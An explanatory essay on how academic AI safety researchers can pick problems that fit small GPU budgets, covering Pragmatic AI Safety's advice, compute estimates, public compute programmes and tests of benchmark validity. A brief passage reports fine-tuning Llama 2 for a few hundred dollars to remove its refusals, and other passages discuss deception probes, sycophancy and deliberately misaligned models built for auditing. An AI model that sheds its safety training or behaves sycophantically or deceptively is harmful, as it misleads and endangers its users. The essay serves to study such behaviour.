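# Choosing AI safety problems suited to academic compute budgets

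## Where the advice comes from

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Much of their work is experimental, which involves measuring how a model behaves and trying to change that behaviour. These experiments run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and most universities have few of them. Academics with any access typically have between one and eight, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), while researchers in industry may have thousands. One response is to choose safety problems that a researcher can measure and that don't require training models on the scale that companies do.

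That advice draws on Hendrycks and Woodside's *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on the internet forums that host much of the discussion of AI risk. Dan Hendrycks was then finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside was an undergraduate on leave from Yale to work with Hendrycks. Hendrycks later became executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and has created several influential benchmarks, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*.

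### Basic terms

Companies build a large AI model in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns from a very large body of data, usually by predicting what comes next in a text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset and costs far less. Companies with very large computing resources train frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and often let outsiders use them only through a website or a paid connection. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training adjusts) and then run, inspect and alter it. A researcher who starts from an open-weight model skips pre-training, because somebody else has already paid for it.

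The unit of compute here is the GPU-day, which is one GPU running for one day, so four GPUs running for a week use 28 GPU-days. A metric is a number, usually computed automatically, that shows whether a method has made progress on a problem. A benchmark combines a metric with a fixed set of test questions or tasks, so different groups can compare results. General capabilities are broad abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning, as opposed to safety properties such as honesty.

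### What Hendrycks and Woodside proposed

Hendrycks and Woodside started from the view that AI was advancing faster than research on its safety. AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, was trained on two GPUs in 2012; ten years later the leading models needed thousands. Older safety research was mostly theoretical and gave newcomers few concrete tasks, while newer experimental work at companies often made models more capable as well. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to complement these approaches with one that many ordinary machine learning researchers could safely join. *Pragmatic AI Safety* rests on three "pillars": borrowing the working habits of machine learning, avoiding advances in general capabilities in the name of safety, and attending to the institutions and incentives around the technology.

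The second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, covers the first pillar most fully and contains most of the material on choosing problems. Hendrycks and Woodside say that machine learning advances through metrics, and that the first step on a new problem is to define a good one. If a problem has a workable metric, someone has already reduced it to something manageable. Researchers can then compare unrelated methods on one scale and detect improvements too small to notice otherwise, which lets small gains accumulate. Hendrycks and Woodside distrust metrics that rely heavily on human judges. People are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and a university team often needs ethics board approval to use them. A group with a few GPUs has another reason to want an automatic score, because it can run only short experiments and needs to learn something from each.

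A metric usually measures progress on what Hendrycks and Woodside call a microcosm, a simpler subproblem that still resembles the larger problem. They compare it to testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel, where conditions are artificial but close enough to the road that the designer can learn from them. Their main machine learning example is ImageNet, an old collection of labelled photographs. Few people care about sorting pictures of cats, but success on ImageNet predicted success on many other vision tasks, and some techniques developed for it later helped with text and speech.

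A small problem is not always a microcosm of a larger one. Some gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves around a board of squares, are too simple to represent anything larger. A difference in scale can also make a small system unrepresentative. Hendrycks and Woodside cite two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They say that researchers could not easily tune BERT to do addition but could tune RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on ten times as much data. In the third post they add that a large system does not behave like the small one it grew from. Researchers who study small models to save money therefore can't assume that their findings will hold for large ones.

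Hendrycks and Woodside come closest to the budget question when they explain why computer vision was so much bigger than research on language. The leading vision conference drew about five times the citations of the leading language conference. Extra data and computing did not reliably help in vision, so a competent researcher with good taste and enough time to tinker could still raise scores with an idea. In language, a larger share of the progress came from applying more data and computing to much the same method. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this made the work less interesting, with little reward outside the very large labs. They observed that academics have strong incentives to work where ideas bring progress. This is an argument from comparative advantage, the principle that a group should take on the work for which it gives up less than others would.

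The fourth post gives an example that supports the claim that ideas can substitute for compute. An early system called iGPT applied the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to images, and it needed so much computing that researchers spent over a year trying to make it efficient. Then the research group Google Brain thought of cutting each image into patches, which reduced the computing enough to make the approach practical and also improved the results. The example is weaker evidence for universities, since the idea came from a company. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warn that researchers without a large budget have an incentive to believe that scale matters less than it does, and this warning applies to any academic who likes their advice.

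They also consider how long the work will last. Machine learning has what they call tsunamis, when a new method makes most older ones irrelevant, as AlexNet did in computer vision and BERT did in language research. They ask the reader to imagine caring about AI safety in the late 2000s. Hardly any technique from that time would have carried over to 2022, but a good dataset might have, as might a community of safety researchers who became professors and trained students. On this reasoning, a small group may do better to build a benchmark than to perfect a method, because the benchmark can stay useful after the models the group could afford to test are obsolete.

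### The academic's position in 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside also gave figures on academic life, rough ones and mostly about leading American departments:

| Item | Figure as of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Length of a PhD | five to six years |
| Lead-author papers at top conferences per PhD | median of two |
| Cost of a graduate student | about $100,000 a year |
| Median computing grant from the National Science Foundation | very roughly $500,000 |
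| Typical award from industry | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Share of papers at the NeurIPS 2021 conference related to safety | about 2%, by Hendrycks's own manual count |

The median grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, supports one student for about five years and leaves nothing for hardware. A student who publishes two lead papers in a whole degree chooses very few problems, so one bad choice can waste much of that time. The rewards are also uneven. Among 2016 papers at the conferences that Hendrycks and Woodside examined, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety work should make up more than 30% of machine learning research, compared with the 2% of NeurIPS papers that were about safety.

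### Rules for picking a project

Hendrycks and Woodside give more direct advice in the fourth post. They recommend working at the "edge of chaos", between areas too confused for anyone to work on productively and areas so orderly that others have already found the easy results. They place much of the thinking about far-future AI risks in the first group. Their model for work at the edge is designing a metric, because it turns a confused problem into one that other people can make progress on.

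They suggest recognising such an area by asking whether it has developed substantially in the past year, whether people have recently begun to describe the problem differently, whether it is still unclear which changes of method will succeed, and whether anyone has almost made something work. They also recommend that a project depart from standard practice in only one or two respects, because a stranger one may baffle readers and a more conventional one adds nothing. They advise researchers to keep a list of ideas that do not work yet and go back to it when the field changes.

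In the same post, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that a researcher's impact is more like a product than a sum of factors such as time, drive, taste, collaborators and GPUs. When one factor is close to zero, the others cannot make up for it. Taken literally, this means that a clever student with almost no compute will achieve almost nothing on a problem that needs a lot of it. To achieve more, the student would have to choose a problem for which a handful of GPUs is enough.

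Their second pillar, minimizing capabilities externalities, rules out some projects whatever the budget. These externalities are side effects of safety research that make models more capable in general. If thousands of researchers took up safety and each made models slightly smarter, the field might bring the danger closer. Truthfulness involves both safety and capabilities. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, suitable confidence in them, and honesty in reporting them. Hendrycks and Woodside count the last two as safety goals, but accuracy is a general capability, so they prefer research on honesty to research on truthfulness. They want researchers to show by measurement that a method improves safety without improving capabilities.

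This rule happens to favour cheap research. In the fifth post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside observe that most work on anomaly detection (spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything the model met in training) takes a fixed model and tries to extract a better warning signal from it. Many methods for correcting a model's confidence also leave the underlying model unchanged. As Hendrycks and Woodside point out, research on a fixed model largely avoids capabilities externalities. It also avoids the cost of pre-training, though they don't draw that conclusion.

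### An inference, and how far the authors support it

The advice that academics choose problems that need little compute is an inference from what Hendrycks and Woodside say about starting from a metric, working on a microcosm, going where ideas count, and building things that last. They don't give this advice themselves in the second post. They describe a field there, and their remark about academics and ideas is meant to explain why computer vision is large.

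None of the other posts gives plainer instructions. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* mentions academic compute most directly. Hendrycks and Woodside note there that researchers rarely study how larger systems withstand deliberate attack, because academics lack the compute, and they list this as a neglected part of the subject. That gives a group that can get the compute a reason to take up a compute-heavy problem rather than avoid it. Hendrycks and Woodside do conclude that the broader machine learning community could work on many of their topics, but they judge suitability by whether a topic is concrete and avoids capabilities externalities. Hendrycks reasoned similarly in a March 2022 comment on the forum post *The role of academia in AI safety* (2022). Without mentioning compute, he said that honesty is easier to work on than "value clarification", the use of AI to do moral philosophy, because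 researchers have made it more concrete.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a supplement to the *Pragmatic AI Safety* sequence, that researchers can do useful work without "strong AI". They mean future systems that nobody had yet, so the argument applies equally to rich and poor laboratories. Hendrycks and Woodside had also promised a sixth post in the sequence, with tips on doing research and finding one's way in the field. Advice about budgets would have fit naturally there, but the sequence's index lists only five posts.

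Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, has since taken a position that is in some tension with the inference. According to its *Compute Cluster*, useful safety research "often requires working with cutting-edge models", which many researchers outside industry cannot afford to run. The Center therefore lets safety researchers use a cluster of 256 data-centre GPUs free of charge.

### The objection that nothing has to change

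Woodside, who posts as ThomasW, has said that the sequence was written partly to state its ideas clearly enough for people to criticise them. Morgan Rogers criticised them in a comment on the second post, saying the message seemed to be that machine learning researchers can make significant progress on safety without really changing what they do. Rogers thought that if safety reduces to finding good metrics for safe behaviour, the field will miss any risk that its benchmarks do not measure, and that finding such risks takes theory.

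Woodside replied that the second post was about how the field makes progress, and that safety techniques came later in the sequence. Woodside agreed that if step-by-step engineering could never make AI safe, people should work on theory however poor its record. But Woodside did not accept the premise, and pointed out that mathematical theory had produced little of practical use in deep learning. Rogers answered that theorists had predicted some failures before anyone saw them in real systems, and that plenty of people were already doing the engineering.

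The dispute matters for small budgets because theory needs almost no compute, which makes it the obvious choice for a department without GPUs. Hendrycks and Woodside advise against that choice, based on theory's track record in improving capabilities. Rogers doubted that this record carries over to safety. Rogers also has the stronger point on metrics. A precise, easily computed score is of little use if it measures the wrong thing, and the second post offers little help in telling when it does.

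### Premises that have dated

Hendrycks and Woodside expected further scaling to be difficult. In setting out the case for slow progress, which they did not necessarily endorse, they estimated that general AI might take 100 million to a billion GPUs, at a cost of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and judged investment to be nowhere near that level. Companies kept scaling, and models kept improving on far fewer chips. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *The Next Generation of Compute Scale* later announced a "dramatic expansion in compute scale", and by the end of 2024 xAI was training a model on 100,000 GPUs, according to Stanford HAI. Universities have even less hope of competing with companies on scale than they did in 2022, and the gap between the models academics can train and the ones that matter most for safety has also grown.

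The contrast between vision and language has narrowed, which helps academics. In 2022 language research looked like a poor choice for a small group because so much of the progress came from scaling. By September 2025 open-weight frontier models were becoming "more capable and widespread", according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Hendrycks co-authored. A university group can now download a strong language model and try out ideas on it, which was the original attraction of vision.

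Hendrycks and Woodside's view of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, needs the most revision. They called it unwieldy, thought its methods might soon become obsolete, and advised safety researchers to prefer other kinds of deep learning. They also set out a case for slow progress, again without necessarily endorsing it, which included the claim that AI was not close to handling long sequences of decisions well. Companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, and sell those models as agents that carry out long tasks. In the 2022 list of open problems, power-averseness (keeping models from gaining more power than they need) and cooperation between AI systems got lower marks for tractability because research on sequential decisions was so immature, but those marks are no longer a reason to pass over either topic.

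## Working out what a budget can run

A researcher can usually estimate in an afternoon whether the available hardware will cover a project:

1. Count the GPUs that the project can use at the same time, and the days for which it can keep them.
2. Multiply the two to get a budget in GPU-days.
3. Estimate the GPU-days that a single run needs.
4. Multiply by the number of runs, including repeats, comparisons and failures.
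5. Time a short trial on the real hardware, and correct the estimate before starting.

A compute budget should count only the GPUs that one project can get, which may be far fewer than the university owns. Australian universities had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). That is about one GPU for every three users, so a student can use four at once only while others use less than their share.

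### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024. It asked what they could use for a single project, rather than what their whole department owned. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or use 8 to 16 for days. Few could rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Of the respondents, 41% said their cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits a job to the GPUs in one machine. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said the waits grew much longer before deadlines.

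The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer. Larger studies found similar figures. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that other people adapt to many tasks. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among those that described their hardware, the median peak speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which equals four A100s, the data-centre GPU most of these papers used. Both studies include papers from companies.

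Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number the author remembered using. In 46% of these cases the author remembered using more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% fewer. Authors suggested that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. A student who budgets for the hardware listed in a similar paper will therefore often have too little.

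### Pre-training

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it would take to pre-train well-known models again with their original recipes. The table gives their times for Pythia, a family of open language models, on three kinds of GPU. The RTX 3090 is a desktop card, and the H100 is the successor to the A100.

| Parameters | Days on four RTX 3090s | Days on four A100s | Days on four H100s |
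|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

On four A100s, pre-training the 1-billion-parameter model takes 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, which a well-equipped academic could manage. The 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 170 days, or 680 GPU-days. Comparing two ways of pre-training doubles these figures, and repeating runs to check the result adds more. Most academics who want to pre-train will have to stay at a few hundred million parameters, which makes sense only if results at that size carry over to larger models.

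These are the best times that Khandelwal and colleagues could reach. They had first tried to calculate the times by dividing the number of operations that training requires by the speed in the manufacturer's specifications. Pythia models trained with default settings took about six times longer than calculated. The calculation assumes that the whole GPU is always busy, but much of the chip sits idle while data moves in and out of memory. The usual ways of counting operations are also approximate and leave out parameter updates.

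Better settings cut the estimated training time for the 1-billion-parameter model on four A100s from 41 days to 18. Some of the improvement came from software that translates the model into faster code for the GPU. The rest came from methods that save memory, such as dividing the model's data among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each. These methods normally slow training down, but the memory they free can let each GPU process more examples at once, which sometimes more than makes up for the slowdown. Khandelwal and colleagues could not tell in advance which combination would work. With more than one GPU, the best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median and 4.7 times as fast as the worst.

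A short trial run gives a more reliable estimate of training time. Khandelwal and colleagues doubled the batch size until the GPU ran out of memory. They then ran one warm-up step, timed three more, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the full run. Testing all the combinations of settings for one model took about two hours on average. The estimate leaves out some of the overhead of a real training run, and researchers should also allow for time spent queuing for GPUs.

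### A fine-tuning example

A common rule of thumb gives the computing that training needs, whether it is pre-training or fine-tuning:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to calculate how the parameters should change.

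Suppose a student wants to fine-tune an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, roughly 7.5 million English words. One run takes 6 × 7 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10^17 operations. An A100 has a peak speed of about 310 trillion operations a second. If it reaches 30% of that, or 93 trillion, it finishes the run in about 75 minutes.

An experiment usually needs more than one run. If the student compares three training methods at six settings each, and repeats each combination five times with different random starting points, the experiment has 90 runs. Together they take about 113 GPU-hours, or 4.7 GPU-days. Four A100s would finish in a little over a day.

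The 30% is an assumption, and a measurement from a trial run should replace it. If the student's code reached only a sixth of the peak, as the default settings did in the Pythia tests, the same 90 runs would take about 8.5 GPU-days, or about two days on four GPUs. This project would still fit its budget, but a project that needs its whole budget at 30% would run out of compute before finishing.

The cost is also modest. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four A100s at $85,000 in 2024. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about $12 per GPU-day, excluding electricity and staff. Reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $45 per GPU-day. At those prices, the 90 runs would cost about $55 on the university's own machine and $210 on a rented one. A group planning to buy needs current quotes and should compare training times as well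 as prices. In 2024, a pair of H100s priced at $60,000 could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model slightly faster than the four-A100 machine.

Safety research has produced striking results on this scale. On a budget of a few hundred dollars, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. The Center for AI Safety lists the work among the projects that used its cluster.

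Many safety experiments run a model without training it. This takes about a third as many operations per token as training, because the model only has to make predictions. But a model writes its answers one token at a time, which tends to use a GPU inefficiently, so an experiment that collects thousands of long answers needs its own trial run.

### Fitting the model into memory

A run that is cheap in GPU-days can still fail because the model does not fit on the GPU. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model need 14 GB. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, needs about 16 bytes for each:

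- two for the parameter itself;
- two for its gradient, which shows how the parameter should change;
- four for a more precise copy of the parameter;
- eight for two running averages that the training method keeps.

For 7 billion parameters that comes to 112 GB, and the intermediate results of the calculation need additional memory. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB, so the student in the example would have to divide the data between at least two GPUs or move some of it to the computer's ordinary memory, which is slow.

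Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, avoid most of this. The researcher freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A typical weight matrix in a model of this size is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. Its adapter is two thin matrices, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is the full size. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, and only these need gradients, precise copies and running averages. If the adapters for the whole model have 40 million parameters, they take about 0.6 GB, so the model and its adapters fit in less than 15 GB. With short texts, training then fits on an RTX 3090, which has 24 GB and cost about $1,300 in 2024.

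Adapters save much less time than memory. The forward and backward passes still go through all the frozen weights, so a run needs at least two-thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning. Adapters also restrict how the model can change, so a researcher studying how full fine-tuning affects a model's safety training can't assume that adapters will have the same effect.

Memory also limits which models a group can run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. Holding them requires two 80 GB A100s, and processing text takes additional memory. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the weights to about 35 GB but reduces accuracy somewhat.

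### The compute divide

Universities used to train many of the largest models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that among 650 notable models, academic labs produced about 65% of the quarter that used the most computing for their time in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, research groups with authors from industry reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts one notable model from academia alone in 2025 and 87 from industry.

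In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents said that a lack of talent limited their choice of projects than said the same of compute. A lack of data was also a more common reason to reject a project than a lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about compute. These results conflict with those of Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that two-thirds of academics rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower.

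Both results can be true if people choose projects that their hardware can run. An academic who gave up on pre-training years ago may no longer feel short of GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues found signs of this sorting. In areas of machine learning where abstracts mention compute more often, academic-only teams write a smaller share of the papers. If people do sort this way, the CSET survey shows that academics can find work that suits their budgets, but it provides little information about the research questions they gave up.

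Academics who choose work that needs little computing power seem to lose only a little recognition. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by the power of the hardware they reported. The top fifth had 84% to 90% of the total computing power each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for factors such as topic and year, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher. The study covers only papers that reported their hardware, and citations don't measure whether a paper made AI safer. Still, the result fits Hendrycks and Woodside's view that a good idea can make up for a small budget, at least on the problems that people with small budgets choose.

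### The case for public compute

Besiroglu and colleagues want governments to give academics more compute and direct it to work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model produces its outputs). They argue that companies have weak incentives to examine their own models thoroughly, because customers can't easily judge the risks and much of the harm from a rushed release would fall on other people. A national facility can also buy and maintain hardware more cheaply than many separate departments. Directing the compute matters because academics with more GPUs could otherwise use them to make models more capable, which is the concern behind Hendrycks and Woodside's second pillar.

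Public compute does not automatically reach the people who have least. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also do a large share of the country's research, so the figures do not prove that the system treated others unfairly. But Allen and Taufer point out that winning resources takes time and administrative help, which poorer institutions lack, and more GPUs alone would not solve that problem.

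### Where to get more compute

The most obvious place for a safety researcher to ask for compute is the Center for AI Safety's free cluster, which has staff to help its users. By September 2025, however, the Center had restricted new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is open to many more people. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining government supercomputers with contributions from companies. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, sets out the rules as of January 2026. Applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the US, but most resources do not require US citizenship. The project must involve AI, and its results must be open. Two kinds of request suit a small research group:

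| | Start-up project | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Length | up to 3 months | up to 12 months |
| Application | online form and an optional page | proposal of about 3 pages |
| Decision | within 2 weeks | within 3 months |
| Best use | testing code and measuring costs | the full experiment |

A start-up project can provide the compute for the short trial in the procedure above. Dahan advises applicants to test on the same or similar hardware, run the job at several sizes, and extrapolate to full size. Reviewers want to see the calculation, and a common mistake is to request resources without connecting them to the planned experiments.

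According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, the call that opened in May 2024 named AI safety as a focus area. Dahan's list for 2026 refers instead to "interpretability, security and trust", so safety researchers may do well to describe their projects in those terms. Graduate students can apply in their own name with a letter from an adviser, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Granted sells help with grant applications, so it is worth confirming this with NAIRR.

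The government systems on Dahan's list included about 1,360 H100-class GPUs. A share of these could support many fine-tuning projects, but xAI was using 100,000 GPUs for one model in 2024. The pilot also offered services from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can help groups that need to test commercial models but can't afford them. But company contributions can stop, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud services were all on pause in January 2026.

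NAIRR's pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF committed $35 million over five years to an operations center for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with its counterpart at the University of Texas at Austin. The center will run a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Those tasks address some of the obstacles that Allen and Taufer describe, but they don't add GPUs.

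US researchers can also apply to ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on government-funded computers. Graduate students and more senior researchers in any field can lead projects, and small requests are approved quickly. The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, so a student starting a PhD now should not rely on it for a whole thesis.

Elsewhere, access depends heavily on the country. Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 GPUs. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, a Swiss researcher expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while a researcher in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find anywhere in the Middle East.

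## Testing whether a problem is suitable

A project can fit a group's budget and still be a poor choice. Hendrycks and Woodside's advice implies four tests, although they never set them out as a checklist:

1. There is a metric, or making one is the project.
2. The small setting resembles the large one.
3. Existing open-weight models are enough.
4. Progress on the metric is not merely progress in general capabilities.

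### A metric, or a project to make one

A researcher can check for a usable metric by scoring two models, or one model before and after a change, and then reading the outputs. The scores should rank the models as a careful reader would. If no metric exists, designing one can be the whole project. The most common mistake is to develop methods before having a metric. A group that has made this mistake has many promising examples but can't tell whether this month's version is better than last month's.

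A metric can also give a high score to a model that lacks the skill being tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). In R-Judge p is 52.7%, so this useless strategy scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Scoring a few trivial strategies before testing any real model would reveal such a flaw and take very little compute.

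Metrics that depend on a model's internals have a similar weakness. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for instance to detect deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes on entirely honest text, and the probes wrongly detected deception. Such probes may be responding to features that often accompany deception, like villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary. A researcher can test for this with examples that share those features but contain no deception.

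### A small setting that resembles the large one

Hendrycks and Woodside warned that findings from small models may not hold for large ones. A project that uses a single model size cannot test whether its findings change with size.

Some problems shrink as models improve, while others grow. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers find hard, now follow ordinary ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly, though it suggests that the dataset may have measured something distinct in earlier models. The same study found that more capable language models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Sycophancy would therefore look milder in small models than in large ones, but it is still a good problem for a small group because scaling alone is unlikely to remove it.

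To test for resemblance, a group can run the same experiment at several sizes:

1. Choose at least four models from one family, with sizes that rise by a similar factor, such as 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 15 billion parameters.
2. Keep the data and the evaluation the same, tune the learning rate for each size, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. At each size, train a control that differs only in the feature under study.
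4. Plot the difference between the model and its control against the logarithm of the parameter count, and fit a line to all but the largest size.
5. Use the line to predict the result for the largest model, with a margin of error, and only then run it.

The line is effect = a + b × log₁₀(parameters), where b is the change for each tenfold increase in size. If the effect is a rate, it is better to convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before taking the difference, because a straight line through raw rates eventually passes 100%. A correct prediction for the 15-billion-parameter model supports extrapolating by about another factor of three. It is weak evidence about a frontier model that may be a hundred times larger. No fitted line can rule out a threshold beyond the data.

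### Open-weight models that are good enough

The models that a group can download must show the behaviour it wants to study. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which studied language models trained to explain the internal activations of other models, needed misbehaving models to audit. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three kinds of bad advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models misbehaved much on other topics, at a rate of 18%. The others had so little wrong with them that no auditor could score above two out of five. A group can check whether a behaviour is common enough to study by measuring it in the candidate models first.

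Some questions require access to a model's training data as well as its weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated which pre-training texts gave rise to certain features inside models. They could search a million web documents because a developer had published its pre-training data, but many developers of open-weight models don't publish theirs.

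### Progress beyond general capabilities

The fourth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post illustrates this test with anomaly detection. Each method scores how unusual an input looks, and researchers grade the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

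Hendrycks and Woodside plotted the anomaly-detection AUROC of various methods against their ImageNet accuracy. More accurate methods tended to detect anomalies better, but the trendline reached only about 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy. If the trend held that far, even a perfect classifier would rank an anomaly below a normal input about one time in eight.

A safety method therefore has to score above the trendline. Suppose the line predicts 80% AUROC for one classifier and 83% for a more accurate one. A technique that brings the first classifier to 83% has beaten the trend by three points if accuracy stayed the same, but has only moved along the line if accuracy rose to match the second classifier's. A project fails this test if its gains disappear in a comparison with an equally capable model.

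Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, applied similar reasoning to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Score many models on many capability benchmarks. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on this combination, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
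4. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, and −100% if it is reversed.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high may be measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. These are some of their results, scored so that higher always means safer:

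| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, with enough context to answer | social bias | 76.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, with ambiguous context | social bias | −37.3% |
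| MACHIAVELLI | harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | resisting the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The choice of metric can decide the result even when the topic stays the same. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had one of 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts:

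Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of q(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that an answer with a given confidence is correct. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has no calibration error, and neither does one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. Comparing the two models by Brier score mostly shows which one is right more often.

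### Objections to the correlation test

The correlation measures whether more capable models score better on safety, but not whether a method that raises the safety score also makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside asked both questions about each research area in 2022. A researcher who keeps the model fixed can use a highly correlated benchmark without advancing capabilities, and can fairly use the Brier score to compare calibration methods. Ren and colleagues reply that norms like keeping the model fixed are weak, and that once a benchmark becomes popular, people will raise their scores any way they can.

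A low correlation proves little by itself, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not guarantee a benchmark's quality. They also left out anomaly detection and transparency, which lacked well-established benchmarks, so a group working on either has to measure the correlation itself.

Results also depend on which models are tested. In their audit of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured how often models correctly recognised harmless records in R-Judge. This rate's correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 for 20. F1's correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for the same 20 models. A group with a new benchmark should therefore test at least 20 models from several developers and report more than one metric. This requires running models but not training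 them.

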